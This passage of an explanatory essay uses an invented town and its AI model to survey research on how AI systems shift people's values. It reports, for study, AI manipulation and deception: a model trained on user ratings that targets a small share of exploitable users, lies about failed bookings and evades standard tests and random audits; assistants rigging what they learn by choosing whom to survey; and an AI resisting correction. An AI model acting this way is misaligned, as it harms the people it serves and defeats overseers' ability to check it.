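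As evidence about people, the simulation is therefore weak. It does show that the loop can run in words as well as in equations, and that a group can converge on the opinions of an authority that has no knowledge of its own. But the simulated people had no friends to talk to and met no new evidence between rounds. Qiu and colleagues accept that the simulation is much simpler than real life and would like later versions to include new evidence, since a belief is only locked in if evidence fails to shift it. (They also analyse logs of real conversations with chatbots, which are better evidence about people.)

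### What a false belief about values would be

The theorem applies to a number that has a true value, and the weight that future generations deserve may not have one. Qiu and colleagues say that where there is no objective truth, a population may converge on harmful beliefs instead, and they give slavery and racism as examples. The fear is reasonable, but judging beliefs harmful requires a standard from outside the model, and people who disagree about how much weight future generations deserve will probably disagree about that standard too.

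Even if there is a true weight, the theorem also requires the residents' reflection on it to be unbiased, and nobody knows whether it is.

For a system that learns values, a more useful standard is what each resident would have concluded by reflecting alone. Colin's 50 is false by that standard if he would have stayed at 30. The model's equations can also describe this case if each resident's measurements centre on her own value instead of a shared μ, as if each hour of reflection gave her a noisy measurement of what she cares about.

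Below the threshold, each resident's aggregate belief then settles on a mixture of her own value and the town's average, with the average's share equal to (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. If that product is 0.5, well below the threshold, every resident ends up halfway between her own value and the average. The standard deviation falls from 20 to 10 and stays there, even though every resident keeps receiving good evidence about what she values. Above the threshold, the differences disappear. Staying below the threshold therefore protects a group looking for one shared answer, but not people whose answers really differ. Any mutual trust between them produces some agreement, because each treats other people's values as evidence about her own.

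### One source that everybody hears

Averaging can also serve a group well. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the economists Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out when it does, for people who each start with an independent, noisy signal about a true value and then repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to. They are naive because they don't adjust for hearing the same information many times. If the network connects everyone, directly or indirectly, and opinions don't cycle forever, the group reaches a consensus equal to a weighted average of its members' initial opinions, where each person's weight measures her influence.

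Golub and Jackson show that such a group, as it grows without limit, reaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Individual errors cancel out when everyone listens equally to everyone, but if everyone listens to one person, they all adopt that person's error, however large the group is.

One of their examples fits the town closely. A central member keeps most of its own view each round and takes a share δ from the rest of the group. Everyone else takes a share w from the centre and keeps the remainder of her own view. The centre's influence on the final consensus is then

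w / (w + δ),

and the size of the group doesn't come into it. If residents take a tenth of their next view from the assistant and the assistant takes a tenth of its next view from them, half of the consensus comes from wherever the assistant started. If it started at 70 and the residents averaged 50, they will all finish at 60, whether there are a thousand of them or a million.

Residents' wariness of the assistant does little to limit its influence if the assistant is equally slow to learn from them. If each side takes only a hundredth of its next view from the other, the assistant still supplies half of the consensus, which just takes longer to form. If the assistant took nine tenths of its next view from the residents while they took a tenth of theirs from it, its influence would fall to 10% and the consensus would be 52. An assistant that starts without a view and weights everyone equally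 adds no opinion of its own, which is why the one that reported accurate averages left the mean at 50.

According to Golub and Jackson, how fast a group agrees has no necessary connection with whether it is right, so fast agreement in the council is not necessarily more suspicious than slow agreement. A group agrees at once whether everyone listens equally to everyone or everyone listens to one person, but it does well in the first case and badly in the second. If people mostly keep their own views but spread a little attention evenly over everyone else, they will reach the truth, though it may take a very long time.

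An assistant with no opinion of its own can still distort the result if it learns from a town whose conversations are already lopsided. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such an AI aggregator to the averaging model. Suppose 750 residents live in the valley and 250 on the hill, and each is ten times as likely to be in contact with a given person from her own side as with one from the other. In the paper's model, a valley resident gives the hill about 3% of her attention, while a hill resident gives the valley about 23%. Without an assistant, the valley would supply about 88% of the eventual consensus, although it has only 75% of the people.

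An assistant that trains on current opinion learns these skewed views and feeds them back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if it updates too fast, essentially no way of weighting the two groups reliably improves on having no assistant across a range of possible networks and habits of use. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings do. Favouring the minority helps only when the two groups are moderately separated. When they mix freely it overcorrects, and when they hardly mix the valley can't correct the hill's mistakes.

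The earlier advice that the assistant should learn quickly from residents addresses a different problem. Fast learning dilutes an opinion that the assistant started with, but it also ties the assistant more closely to opinions that it and the social network have already shaped. A designer who wants to avoid both problems would give the assistant no starting opinion and let it update slowly.

### What weakens the loop

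People may hold on to their own views. Suppose that each month every resident moves a tenth of the way towards the average and also a tenth of the way back towards where she began. The standard deviation then levels off at 10 instead of falling to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues note that disagreement often lasts in models with stubborn members. But stubbornness only reduces the loop's effect. A council that saw the standard deviation hold steady at 10 might think it reflected the residents' settled opinions, even though it would return to 20 if the assistant stopped reporting averages.

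Outside evidence weakens the loop if people still pay attention to that evidence. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, but they leave open how these interact with the loop. Both are more promising for the question about the landfill than for the question of how much weight to give future generations.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, list several things that could reduce the pull towards sameness, including varied prompts, models from different cultures, and people who check the advice or distrust machines altogether. They also explain why removing machine-written text from training data is not enough. If people have already changed their minds after talking to a model, the text they write without help will carry its influence too. They describe the full loop, in which models make people's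 output more alike and then train on that output, as still unstudied.

Several smaller assistants may do better than one large one. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, having two local aggregators improves learning compared with having none. Each aggregator learns about one topic from the people who know most about it. Replacing the two with a single global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. In the town, one assistant might learn about the wells from the people who draw water from them, and another about the clinic from its patients. This helps with questions that some residents know more about than others, but it isn't obvious who the local experts would be on how much the future matters.

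Personalised assistants are a more doubtful remedy. Qiu and colleagues argue that they only shrink the echo chamber from the whole population to a single user. With one person and one assistant, N is 2, so by the formula the two would have to trust each other completely or almost completely to reach the threshold. But a person may well trust a private assistant she has used for years far more than she trusts a public one.

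Personalisation can also divide a town into clusters. Suppose the assistant groups residents by whether they started below or above 50, and tells each resident their own group's average. If the first answers follow a bell curve, these averages are about 34 and 66. After ten rounds, the standard deviation within each group has fallen from about 12 to about 4, but across the whole town it has fallen only from 20 to about 16.5. The council would see a town still divided and might conclude that the assistant had little effect, although it had produced most of the agreement within each group.

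## When a system gains by changing the people it learns from

When an assistant only reports averages, the residents' answers converge as a side effect, and the assistant gains nothing from it. But if the builders score the assistant on how satisfied the residents are and keep whatever adjustments raise the score, the assistant can raise its score either by getting residents what they want or by leading them to want what they were going to get anyway.

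Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it. She judges that the assistant has served her well, though her earlier self might be horrified.

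### Why agreement can raise the score

Alice has only her own dinner to settle, but the town has to settle on one budget for 1,000 people. Suppose a resident's dissatisfaction with the budget is the square of the gap between her answer and the weight the budget gives to future generations, divided by 100. (The figures are again invented.) The average dissatisfaction is then

(variance of the answers + (mean answer − budget's weight)²) / 100.

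With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, the best possible budget gives the future a weight of 50 and still leaves an average dissatisfaction of 4 points, all of it due to the residents' differences. If the assistant halves the standard deviation to 10, average dissatisfaction drops to 1. The exact formula doesn't matter much. If dissatisfaction were simply the size of the gap, halving the spread would still halve the average, from about 16 to about 8.

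The assistant gains more if the council has already committed to a weight of 60. The residents then start at 5 points, 4 from their differences and 1 because their mean is not 60. Moving them to a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 reduces the total to 1. This is exactly the change in the town's first report, and the assistant would have earned a better score for it even if no builder had mentioned agreement.

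This argument depends on everyone having to live with the same decision. If the assistant can serve each resident separately, differences in taste don't hurt its performance, because it can give a good lentil recipe to one resident and a good lamb recipe to another. The assistant might still gain by steering people towards dishes that rarely go wrong, but their tastes would converge only if the same dishes were easy for everyone.

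Scarcity can reverse the incentive to make people agree. If ten residents each want a different appointment time at the clinic, they can all have it, but if they all want nine o'clock, nine will be disappointed. An assistant scored on their satisfaction would gain by making their preferences more varied. So an incentive to make people easier to satisfy favors agreement in some settings, such as a shared public budget, but not in all.

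### Choosing what to learn by choosing whom to ask

The assistant can also influence what it concludes about the residents without changing their minds. To describe this precisely, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a system's history as the full sequence of its actions and observations. A learning process is a rule that takes a complete history and assigns a probability to each reward function that people might hold. Because the history includes the system's own actions, those probabilities can depend on what the system does.

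Suppose someone tells a system to maximise whatever reward was written in an envelope an hour ago. The system can open the envelope to find out what the reward was, but it can't change what was written then. If the instruction instead refers to whatever will be written in the envelope an hour from now, the system can write the reward itself.

Only the first of these is *uninfluenceable learning*, in which the system's actions can reveal what people value but cannot change what it will conclude they value. Armstrong and colleagues' definition requires a fixed link between each way the world might be and the reward function that would be right in that world. The system's conclusion from a history h must then equal

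P(R given h) = the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P(R given w) × P(w given h).

The system's actions can affect only the last factor, its evidence about the world it is in. Updating on that evidence is ordinary Bayesian learning about a fact.

A weaker requirement is that the process be unriggable, which means that the system's plan of action doesn't change the reward function it should expect to learn. This expected reward function is the average of those the system might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, and it must be the same for every plan, starting from any point in the history. Otherwise the process is riggable, and the system can steer its own learning.

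Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the reply as final. In the town's version, the assistant may hold one meeting, either in the valley or on the hill, and must take that neighbourhood's answer as the whole town's. If the answer is "favour the present", the assistant mends the roads, which is easy, and scores 10. If the answer is "favour the future", it must get the landfill lined, which is hard, and scores 1. The kind of learning involved depends on what the assistant expects to hear.

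| What the assistant expects | Chance of concluding "present" if it asks the valley | Chance if it asks the hill | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valley will say "present" and the hill "future" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They will agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

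In the first row, the assistant determines what it "learns" by choosing whom to ask. It would ask the valley even if hiring the valley's hall lowered its score by a point and the hill's hall were free, because 9 is still better than 1. Yet that point is wasted whichever policy the town prefers. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads a system to choose a plan that is certain to be worse by every standard it might learn. With any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the system choose such a plan.

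The last two rows have the same percentages, but the neighbourhoods can disagree in only one of them. Suppose the valley would say "present" and the hill "future". If the assistant's learning only revealed a fact about the town, asking the valley would prove that the town favours the present, and asking the hill would prove that it favours the future. Both can't be true, so there is no fact for the assistant to discover, and its choice of meeting decides the outcome. In the third row the neighbourhoods always agree, so the choice of meeting doesn't affect the outcome.

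A system can also exploit an unriggable process. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing system gets White or Black, and the system is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the system can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is 50% with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The system still does better by swapping, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

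Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected conclusions and therefore the same best behaviour. But the counterpart may have to learn odd reward functions. For the second row of the table, if both neighbourhoods favour the present, one such counterpart would adopt one and a half times the "present" reward minus half the "future" reward. It would then be penalised for doing things that a future-minded town would have liked, even though nobody in the town asked for that penalty.

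They tested the child's problem with a simple agent that learned by trial and error on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent on either side. Banking was worth 10 points and medicine 1, and each move subtracted 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent learned to walk to the mother before collecting the money. Her answer was predictable, but the rule made the agent a banker only if it asked her. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither. It stayed undecided and took the money, which was worth 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. The town's assistant could have a similar reason never to hold its survey.

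A survey of individuals would give the assistant finer control than a choice between two meetings. Suppose it can choose which 100 residents to survey, and after a year of conversation it knows roughly where everyone stands. If the first answers follow a bell curve, about 105 residents gave answers between 57 and 63. If the assistant surveyed 100 of them, it would find a mean of about 60 and a standard deviation of less than 2. It could then report a far tighter consensus than in its original report, though nobody had changed their mind or given a false answer. A random sample of 100 would probably have had a mean within a few points of 50 and a standard deviation close to 20.

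Armstrong and colleagues note that, under their definitions, a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the system can influence the people who modify it. To make it uninfluenceable, people would have to settle a great deal in advance. A council may reasonably want to keep the power to correct its assistant, but the council then has to watch for attempts by the assistant to steer those corrections.

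### A person whose reward function changes

The table assumed that each neighbourhood's answer was fixed before the assistant arrived. If the assistant can first persuade both neighbourhoods to say "present", even the third row becomes riggable. Carroll and colleagues modelled this possibility.

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. Each action may change the state of the world, s, and one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a second thing that can change, the person's cognitive state, θ. This covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action now moves both the world and the person to new states, with probability

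T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a),

and each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The same action can therefore be worth 10 to someone in one state of mind and −100 to the same person in another.

Somebody has to decide which state of mind does the scoring. Developers who assume that preferences stay fixed make this decision without noticing it. A recommender system, for example, usually counts a click when it happens, and the click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Adding up the clicks gives

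R_θ0(first step) + R_θ1(second step) + R_θ2(third step) + …,

with a possibly different judge for every step. Carroll and colleagues call this sum the real-time reward. A training method that treats it as the verdict of one unchanging person gives the system credit for improving its service, and gives it the same credit for turning her into someone who scores it more highly. (They compare eight ways of choosing the judge, each of which either permits unwanted influence or rules out nearly all useful action.)

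In this model, a system influences a person if the person's reward function develops differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate plans, so it applies to systems with no concept of persuasion.

Their example of Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows how the incentive depends on the planning horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward. Bob initially gives the system 10 points for each step in which it leaves him alone and −100 points for showing him conspiracy theories. Once it has shown him some, he gives it 100 points each time it shows him more.

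- Over one step, leaving Bob alone earns 10 points and influencing him earns −100.
- Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20, while influencing him earns −100 + 100 = 0.
- Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30, but influencing him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

The system therefore changes Bob if it looks more than two steps ahead, and otherwise leaves him as he is. His initial objection counts only once in the sum, while his approval counts at every later step.

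Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person with two possible reward functions who can't go back once the system has changed her. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step in the long run by changing her than by leaving her as she is, every optimal policy will change her once the horizon is long enough. This is because changing her loses a limited amount of reward, while the gain grows with every further step. Suppose that in the town, a campaign of reminders would annoy the average resident by 24 points once, and then cut monthly dissatisfaction with the budget from 5 points to 1. The lower dissatisfaction would offset the initial annoyance after six months, so an assistant scored over three months would leave the residents alone, but one scored over a year would begin the campaign.

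The system can gain even if the changed person does not approve of what it does. In another of their examples, a person gives the system 5 points for leaving her alone and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she gives 25 points for being left alone and 20 for more influence. She prefers to be left alone both before and after the change. Yet over three steps, the system gets only 15 points for leaving her alone, while influencing her twice and then stopping gets it 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains because its influence raises her scores for both actions by 20 points. An assistant could similarly raise its score by making residents easier to please about everything, without changing how much they disagree over future generations.

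A short horizon removes the incentive in Bob's case but can create others. Clickbait gets an immediate click and later leaves the reader disillusioned, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it while the reader still falls for it. With a longer horizon, the system also accounts for the later loss. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that longer horizons might also let a system learn to make its users addicted, which takes more steps and brings its reward later.

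### What trained systems have learned to do

Proving in a model that a system would gain by influencing people does not show that a trained system will learn to do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) studies systems that change the data they will later receive, and distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance, revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system actually does it. For instance, a recommender might gain by driving away users who are hard to please, but fail to do so because predicting who will leave is too difficult.

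A system that behaves well may have no incentive to do otherwise, or it may not have learned to exploit one yet. To address this, Krueger and colleagues designed extremely simple environments, which they call unit tests, where they could be confident that a system would pursue any incentive its training revealed. Carroll and colleagues report that Krueger's group argued that training a system to optimize only for its next step may hide the incentive from it, but that other details of the training can accidentally reveal it.

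A language model may produce manipulative replies without any incentive to do so. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that models may be imitating manipulation in novels and other training text, though it also lists training for human approval as a possible cause. To separate the two, an experimenter has to compare a model before and after training on approval.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in an early experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the experimenters trained the model towards its highest-rated replies and away from its lowest-rated ones, then let the new version talk to users.

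The original model behaved acceptably in nearly all the test conversations. But within a few rounds it had learned to encourage users' harmful wishes, to agree with their political opinions however extreme, and to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar problems.

In one setting, the simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful. If they went ahead, they had a good experience, which could improve their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often. This experiment is the closest to Bob's case, because the model got higher ratings by changing what users did before they rated it again. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting is unrealistic.

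They then made only some of the users exploitable. Even when 2% of users would reward harmful replies, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. In the town, 2% would be 20 residents, and a council that read the conversations of 50 residents chosen at random would have about a 35% chance of missing all 20. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reliably reveal the problem either. With only 2% of users exploitable, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's.

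Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder to detect.

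These results are good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to exploit the people who give them, but much weaker evidence about convergence. No real users took part, and the experimenters didn't measure whether anyone's values changed or came closer together. The political conversations rewarded the model for telling each user what that user already thought, which would probably preserve a town's disagreements rather than end them. Williams and colleagues defend using simulated users by arguing that the result needs only a small minority of real people to give exploitable ratings. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on approval led models to mislead human raters on lower-stakes tasks.

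### Whether the horizon is long enough

Someone might reply that this incentive doesn't apply to present chat models, because their training rewards a single answer or a short conversation, while changing how much someone cares about future generations could take months. If training never connects a remark with a rating given months later, it can't teach a model to make the remark to get that rating.

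Bob's example supports this reply, since the system leaves him alone unless it looks more than two steps ahead. So does a result from Williams and colleagues, who tried training over as many as ten steps. The training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They blame the training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer horizons improve. Their experiment doesn't test that prediction, and it used 2024 methods, so it can't show what later systems will learn.

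However, nearly all the harmful behaviour they found came from horizons of one or two steps, so short horizons don't stop a model from exploiting ratings within a conversation. The timing of the rating also matters. If Bob scores the system only after it has changed him, his earlier objection is never counted, and the system gains by influencing him even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual training of chat models on human preferences is similar, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected their judgement.

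A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. Suppose the builders want residents to be satisfied at the end of the year. They train a model to predict, from a resident's situation and a possible message, how satisfied she will be in December. The assistant then sends whichever message has the highest prediction. It plans nothing beyond that message. But the builders keep retraining the predictor on new results, so its predictions come to include the effects of everything the current assistant is likely to do afterwards.

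Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle matches a standard method for solving long-horizon problems, which alternates between estimating how well the current policy performs and improving it. If the predictions are accurate enough, the assistant ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole year. In practice, the predictions may be poor, people's circumstances change, and other software often filters what a recommender shows. Carroll and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how much these factors limit the effect.

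In the town's case, the objection is strongest against the idea that the assistant learned from ratings of single conversations to influence residents over a long period. It is much weaker if the builders choose between versions of the assistant based on yearly satisfaction. The council should therefore ask which measurements the builders use to choose the version residents get, how long after a conversation they take them, and whether the assistant has had a chance to influence the people who supply them.

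## Deciding which changes of mind count as people's own

The builders' records may show the council that the assistant had an incentive to change residents' minds. Even then, a resident's new view could be her own, because an adviser with something to gain can still give good advice. The council's assessor therefore needs a standard for telling people's own changes of mind from the rest, and she needs to choose it before she measures anything. Otherwise she won't know what to count, and she may be tempted to pick whichever standard gives the answer the council wants.

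She could compare each resident with how that resident would have been without the system, or would be after ideal reflection. She could ask residents whether they approve of the change. Or she could look at how the change came about, or at what the system was trying to do.

Vera, who learned and checked a true fact about the landfill, and Colin, who got three hundred reminders, are good test cases because both went from 30 to 50. So did Ines, another invented resident. She spent several evenings asking the assistant about the ethics of the question, and it gave her six good arguments for counting future people heavily. She looked hard for flaws and found none. The assistant could also have given her six equally good arguments on the other side, such as that later generations will probably be richer and that plans for the next century usually fail, but it mentioned none of them.

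Most people would accept Vera's change of mind as her own, reject Colin's and hesitate over Ines's. A usable standard should at least distinguish Vera's case from Colin's and give the assessor some reason for her decision about Ines.

### How they would have been without the system

Under the simplest standard, any departure from what people would have valued without the system counts as the system's influence. Max Harms, who works on making AI systems correctable by the people in charge of them, said he couldn't formally define the difference between good counsel and manipulation, so he proposed penalising the AI for both as a stopgap. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses this proposal in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Without the assistant, Vera, Colin and Ines would all still be at 30, so this standard attributes a 20-point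 change in each of them to the assistant.

Harms knew that his rule would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, since a plain fact can also change what someone wants. Harms replied in the comments that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. He had once taken a detour on his drive home after learning that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his plan but not his values. An AI following his rule could tell him that a shop is closed, but it couldn't tell him harrowing stories about pigs to change how much he cares about pigs. Byrnes then added a note that his objection might be overstated.

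This distinction helps with Vera, but the town's survey doesn't capture it. Her 30 could have meant that she cared little about people a century from now, or that she cared a good deal but thought nobody could help them. The assessor can separate the two by adding a question that fixes the facts: "Suppose the landfill will poison the wells in eighty years unless the town lines it. How much weight should future generations get?" If Vera would have answered 50 at the start and answers 50 now, only her beliefs about the landfill have changed. Colin would still have gone from 30 to 50, and so would Ines, because her arguments were about how to weigh people's interests, not about the landfill. However, the council has to ask such questions before the assistant arrives, and residents learn something from being asked. Harms also accepts that an AI could warp his values by telling him a series of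 facts, so a resident whose change began with a fact may still need a closer look.

Kanwal and Tran take it for granted that AI systems will influence people, and propose limiting how much. At each step they measure the gap between the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy. The gaps, added up over time, must stay within a budget:

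gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(T) ≤ B.

Suppose the steps are months and the baseline is no assistant. If Vera jumped by 20 points in the first month and stayed there, her gaps over the year add up to 12 × 20 = 240. If Colin rose evenly to 20 points in month twelve, his add up to 130. With a budget of 200, the assistant would have broken the rule by telling Vera about the landfill and kept to it while wearing Colin down. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit the speed of change. (Their formula limits the size of the gap at each step, but their description suggests a limit on how fast it grows.) A speed limit would count even more against Vera's change, because her gap grew by 20 points in one month, while Colin's never grew by more than 2. People often change their minds quickly when they learn something and slowly when someone wears them down, so a limit on the amount or speed of change can easily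 block the learning and allow the wearing down.

A budget of this kind also has to apply to each resident separately. The assistant that only reported accurate averages left the town's mean at 50, but the resident who began at 90 dropped to 64. An assessor who compared only means would find no influence.

Choosing a baseline is also a judgement. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for a teaching system. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly where people's existing preferences come from discrimination, addiction or violence. Residents without an assistant would still have read the newspaper and listened to their neighbours, and some would have been bullied into their views.

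A commenter on Nora Ammann's essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* suggests using the baseline differently, by requiring the AI's actions to be acceptable by the values a person would have had without the AI, however far her actual values moved. This would rule out the worst cases, where a system leads people to values they would otherwise have found appalling. The commenter admits that it could also block good changes that only the AI would have brought about. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* treats that as a failure too, since it holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept quiet about the landfill to leave Vera at 30 would have no influence to report, but it would have served her badly.

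### How they would be after ideal reflection

Byrnes also considers judging an AI's influence on a person by the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time and good conditions in which to think. By this standard, the AI counsels her when it moves her towards those conclusions and manipulates her when it moves her away from them.

Suppose somebody could know these conclusions, and they are 55 for Vera, 30 for Colin and 40 for Ines. Vera began 25 points away from her considered view and is now 5 points away, so the assistant helped her. Colin began at his considered view and is now 20 points from it, so the assistant manipulated him. Ines began 10 points below hers and is now 10 points above it, so she is as far away as before. The same six arguments would count as help if her considered view were 45 and as manipulation if it were 35.

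This matches most people's first reactions fairly well, but only because of the numbers in the example. If Colin's considered view had been 60, three hundred reminders would have brought him closer to it and so would count as help. Someone who thinks it is wrong to wear people down, even when the result is good, will want a standard that covers the method.

For the assessor there is a worse problem. To use this standard she has to know what residents would conclude on reflection, and that is the very thing the assistant says it has found. If she accepts its estimate that everyone would settle at 60, every push towards 60 counts as help and the assistant passes automatically. She would need an estimate from somewhere else. (Whether ideal reflection has a definite result at all is also in dispute.)

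Byrnes also worries about whether people could still correct an AI with this aim. An assistant convinced that its reminders were leading residents to their considered views would have a reason to resist if the council told it to stop.

### Whether they approve

Asking people takes less work, but the answer depends on when the assessor asks. Colin sincerely holds his new view, so he will probably say now that he is glad he changed. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy afterwards about having been brainwashed, and he thinks the judgement should come beforehand.

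Kanwal and Tran nevertheless rely on hindsight in one of their constraints, which requires that a person not be too dissatisfied with the course of events when she looks back from her final preferences. By itself, this constraint would accept nearly any change that was thorough enough. They also set a budget on influence, which should rule out changes that this constraint wrongly allows, but the budget can permit Colin's slow drift.

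Asking people afterwards whether they approve is still useful for ruling out changes of mind that aren't their own. If Colin learns about the three hundred reminders and says he feels used, the assessor has good reason not to count his 50 as his own, but she learns little if he says he doesn't mind.

Asking people beforehand works better, but their consent doesn't cover everything that might follow. One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that people can consent to having someone work on their minds, and that we then call it therapy or life coaching. Another replies that many people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated. When they agreed, they were relying on a prediction of how it would go.

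A different commenter starts from the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed for beliefs. Roughly, it is

P(A, given that I will later give A probability x) = x.

If I knew that seeing tomorrow's forecast would make me think rain 80% likely, I should think it 80% likely now. This principle fails when I don't trust what will change my mind. I shouldn't doubt what I had for lunch just because I expect to forget it, and if I expect to be drunk tonight, I shouldn't adopt tonight's opinion of my driving. The commenter calls a process of change legitimate if the person would adopt its result now if they knew it. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider that change legitimate.

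The assessor could put this question to residents at the start of the year. Vera would probably say that if a county survey would change her answer to 50, then 50 is the better answer. Colin would probably not say the same of an answer he reached after three hundred reminders. Ines's answer would depend on how the process was described. She would defer to the result of hearing six good arguments, but perhaps not if the person giving them had held back six others. Residents' answers are only as reliable as the description they are given of what will happen, and the assistant may be the only one able to give that description. The commenter accepts that which processes are legitimate remains a big question, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values.

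A commenter describes, with low confidence in the details, another approach, proposed by ARC Theory, a group of alignment researchers. The AI would act only if the person's possible future selves approved on the whole, including those from futures in which it had acted differently. Each self would have an honest AI to tell them what the other futures were like. One future Colin had the reminders and likes the result, but the many who never had them would object when they learned about him.

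The proposal gives a less certain answer for Ines. Suppose she would end at 50 after hearing only the arguments for the future, at 20 after hearing only those against, at 35 after hearing both and at 30 after hearing neither. Weighting all four equally gives an average of about 34, well short of 50. But somebody has to choose the weights, and if one-sided conversations in favour of the future counted for half and the other three shared the rest equally, the average would be about 39. The commenter lists the need for a reasonable way to weight the possible actions as one of the proposal's difficulties.

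### How the change came about

Colin's case looks wrong because of what happened to him, whatever he thinks of it now. Under a standard based on process, the assessor therefore checks whether the assistant was honest and open about what it was doing, whether it gave reasons that residents could judge for themselves, and whether they could refuse.

Ammann emphasizes control. She considers a change in someone's values illegitimate when that person can't direct it, can't slow, stop or redirect it once it has begun, or is seriously hampered in doing so. Her main example is the recommender system, which changes what people want without meaningfully involving them and makes the change harder for them to correct, for instance by ordering what they see or exploiting psychological weaknesses. An assistant that guesses what someone wants for dinner will guess better if that person's tastes narrow to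 burgers and fries, so their tastes may narrow even though nobody planned it.

By this standard, Vera's change of mind is her own. She could have ignored what the assistant told her, but she looked up the survey. Colin's change of mind is not his own, because he never asked for the reminders and they gave him nothing to assess.

Ines's case is harder to classify. She started the conversations, could have stopped at any time and heard only good arguments. But she couldn't correct for arguments that she didn't know were missing. Ammann counts the ordering of recommendations among the things that hamper people, and would presumably count leaving arguments out as well. Any adviser omits nearly everything, though, and how much omission is too much remains open.

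Kanwal and Tran's honesty constraint, which they call epistemic integrity, forbids any expected increase in the factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It covers only errors of fact and not moral disagreement, which keeps the system from treating its own ethics as a correction. All three residents' cases satisfy the constraint, because Vera's beliefs became more accurate, Colin's beliefs about facts didn't change, and Ines learned six true things. A commenter on Byrnes's essay makes the general point that a system can probably steer people with selected truths while their beliefs only become more correct. An assessor who checks the assistant's statements for accuracy will therefore catch lies but miss most of what worries the council.

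Philosophers have asked a similar question about when a desire is a person's own. On John Christman's account, the answer depends on how the desire developed. As Mele (1993) quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman also requires that nothing blocked her reflection, and that the reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

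This gives the assessor something to do. Colin was hardly aware of the reminders, so she can print all three hundred, let him read them in one sitting and see whether he objects. She can show Vera her conversation about the soil and expect no objection. Ines needs more than a transcript, because the transcript looks fine. She needs the six missing arguments. Suppose that after reading them she drops from 50 to 42. Then 8 of her 20 points depended on the omission, and 12 survived it. (The true share could be larger, since people often give less of a hearing to arguments that arrive after they have made up their minds.)

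The weakness is that the reminders have already shaped Colin by the time he reads the log, so he may no longer be inclined to resist. Christman's further conditions are meant to deal with this, but the assessor can't easily tell whether Colin meets them. She could show his log, without his name, to residents who had no such reminders. The reminders wouldn't have influenced their judgment, but she would learn about their resistance rather than Colin's.

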